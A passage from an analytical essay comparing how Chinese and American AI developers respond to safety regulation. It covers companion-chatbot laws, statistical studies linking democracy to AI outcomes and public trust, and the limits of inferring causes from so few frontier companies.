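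Market structure may also help explain who publishes safety information. Jernite and colleagues count 15 Chinese organisations that have released open-weight models with at least 250 billion parameters since the start of 2025, compared with four American ones. A company that gives its model away earns less from each user and has less money for tests. Mistral also releases open weights, so in this respect it is more like the Chinese developers than like Anthropic. However, releasing open weights does not prevent disclosure, since Meta published its first safety framework while it was still giving away its Llama models.

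The content of the rules explains more of the gap in disclosure. California requires large developers to publish a framework for catastrophic risks, while no binding Chinese rule does. Chinese developers have generally done what the CAC checks, so many would probably publish such frameworks if it required them, though the frameworks might still be poor. American developers had begun to publish theirs before the law required it, so the law cannot fully explain why they do.

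Chinese and American rules are most alike on AI companions. National Law Review's *California Enacts Companion Chatbot Child Safety Requirements* describes a law signed on 10 September 2026. Companies must find out users' ages or give everyone the protections meant for children. By default, a child can chat for only one hour at a time and two hours a day. China's rules also treat children and adults differently.

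American and Chinese companies have both withdrawn features under this kind of pressure. In November 2025 the American company Character.AI stopped under-18s from holding open-ended conversations with its characters, after bereaved families sued it, but let adults continue. In China, the closures of summer 2026 affected adults as well. Companions are Character.AI's whole business, whereas the Chinese companies had much larger products to protect. The type of penalty also matters, because a suspension can close an app overnight, whereas a court award costs money. This part of the difference does come from China's political system, since a Chinese company has little hope that a judge will quickly overrule the CAC.

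### Studies of many countries

Statistical studies cover more countries, but they mostly measure things other than how developers respond to safety regulation. The political scientist Filgueiras compared 30 developing countries and found that authoritarian ones had better AI development outcomes. The data came from the OECD and from an index of political and economic change by the Bertelsmann Stiftung, a German foundation.

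Filgueiras used fuzzy-set comparative analysis, which gives each country a score from 0 to 1 for how far it belongs to a group such as "authoritarian" or "successful in AI". It then looks for conditions that regularly accompany the outcome. The usual measure is

*consistency = sum of min(X, Y) / sum of X*

where *X* is a country's score on the condition and *Y* is its score on the outcome. Suppose three countries score 0.9, 0.6 and 0.2 for authoritarianism, and 0.8, 0.7 and 0.1 for success in AI. The smaller scores in each pair are 0.8, 0.6 and 0.1, which add up to 1.5. Dividing by 1.7, the sum of the authoritarianism scores, gives a consistency of 0.88. Researchers usually treat a value this high as a sign that the condition may be sufficient for the outcome.

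The method suits small samples, but its results depend on where the researcher sets the boundaries between groups. Five yes-or-no conditions can combine in 32 ways, and the study has too few countries to cover them all. Even if the result is right, it concerns what countries achieve in AI. A government can be good at promoting AI while the country's developers never test for dangerous capabilities.

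Public opinion bears more directly on developers' incentives, because customers who distrust AI may demand more evidence of safety. *Democracy and AI Acceptance* (Kiss and Rosa-García, 2025) combined a survey of 48,340 adults in 47 countries with a ten-point democracy index. People in more democratic countries accepted and trusted AI less. Without controls, each extra point on the index was associated with a country's average acceptance score being 0.133 lower. With controls for income, age, education and knowledge of AI, the difference was 0.046, with a standard error of 0.018. With the same controls, democracy was still associated with people considering AI less trustworthy, but no longer with their being less willing to rely on it.

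The pattern held when Kiss and Rosa-García excluded China, Saudi Arabia, the United Arab Emirates and Egypt. But their fullest model uses 11 explanatory variables for 47 countries, or about four countries per variable, and they warn against reading the result as cause and effect. People in authoritarian countries may also be more reluctant to criticise a technology that their government promotes. If the result is sound, Chinese developers face less public suspicion than American ones, which would weaken one source of pressure for safety. The result would not show how developers respond to that pressure.

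Causation may also run the other way. Kiss and Rosa-García cite a study by Chehoudi of 72 countries from 2010 to 2023, which found that more intensive AI development was associated with lower levels of democracy. To reduce this problem, Kiss and Rosa-García repeated their analysis with democracy scores from 2017, before the AI boom, and got similar results.

Prabhakar and colleagues come closest to comparing rules. They designed a scoring system for the AI policies of seven countries and the EU, based on official documents up to August 2026. It assesses whether a government's policies cover serious risks and whether its institutions could carry out those policies. It measures only what is on paper, and they chose the eight cases for variety, so the scores could not show that a country's income or regime causes it to adopt strict rules.

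### What so few cases allow

Very few countries have frontier developers. The nine companies in the Future of Life Institute's index come from the United States, China and France. Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law* says that the law covers only five to eight companies and that no current model meets its computing threshold. But in October 2025 the Carnegie Endowment cited outside estimates that a few models already did, including some from OpenAI and xAI.

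Samples as small as the index's can easily mislead. Counting Google DeepMind as American, all five American developers in the index had published a safety framework, while Mistral and the three Chinese developers had not. Being American fits these data better than being in a democracy, though a researcher might conclude from the Chinese companies' results that democracy makes developers publish. If the five frameworks had been spread among the nine companies at random, there would be a 1 in 126 (0.8%) chance that all five went to American companies, and a 4 in 84 (about 5%) chance that none went to the three Chinese companies.

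Neither percentage is very reliable. Companies in the same country share laws, investors and customers, and often hire each other's staff, so the nine companies are effectively three cases, one per country. With only three countries, almost anything that sets the United States apart could explain the result, including its supply of chips or the size of its companies.

A few cases can still disprove a sweeping claim. Mistral's case shows that a democratic government and a binding AI law are not enough to make a developer publish a safety framework. Singapore's case shows that a government can restrict political competition without imposing strict AI rules. These cases cannot show how much each condition matters on average.

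Following one company across several countries would be more informative than comparing different companies, because its owners, staff and finances stay the same while the rules change. Meta has published a safety framework at home but refused to sign the European code, so its response depends on what a government asks for. Chinese developers could soon provide a better test. New York's law can apply to a company based anywhere if its model operates in the state. Alibaba's annual revenue is far above the law's $500 million threshold, so if it trained a model with more than 10²⁶ operations and offered it in New York, it would have to publish a framework for catastrophic risks. If it did so promptly and in detail, that would suggest the content of Chinese rules, more than China's political system, had kept it from publishing one before.
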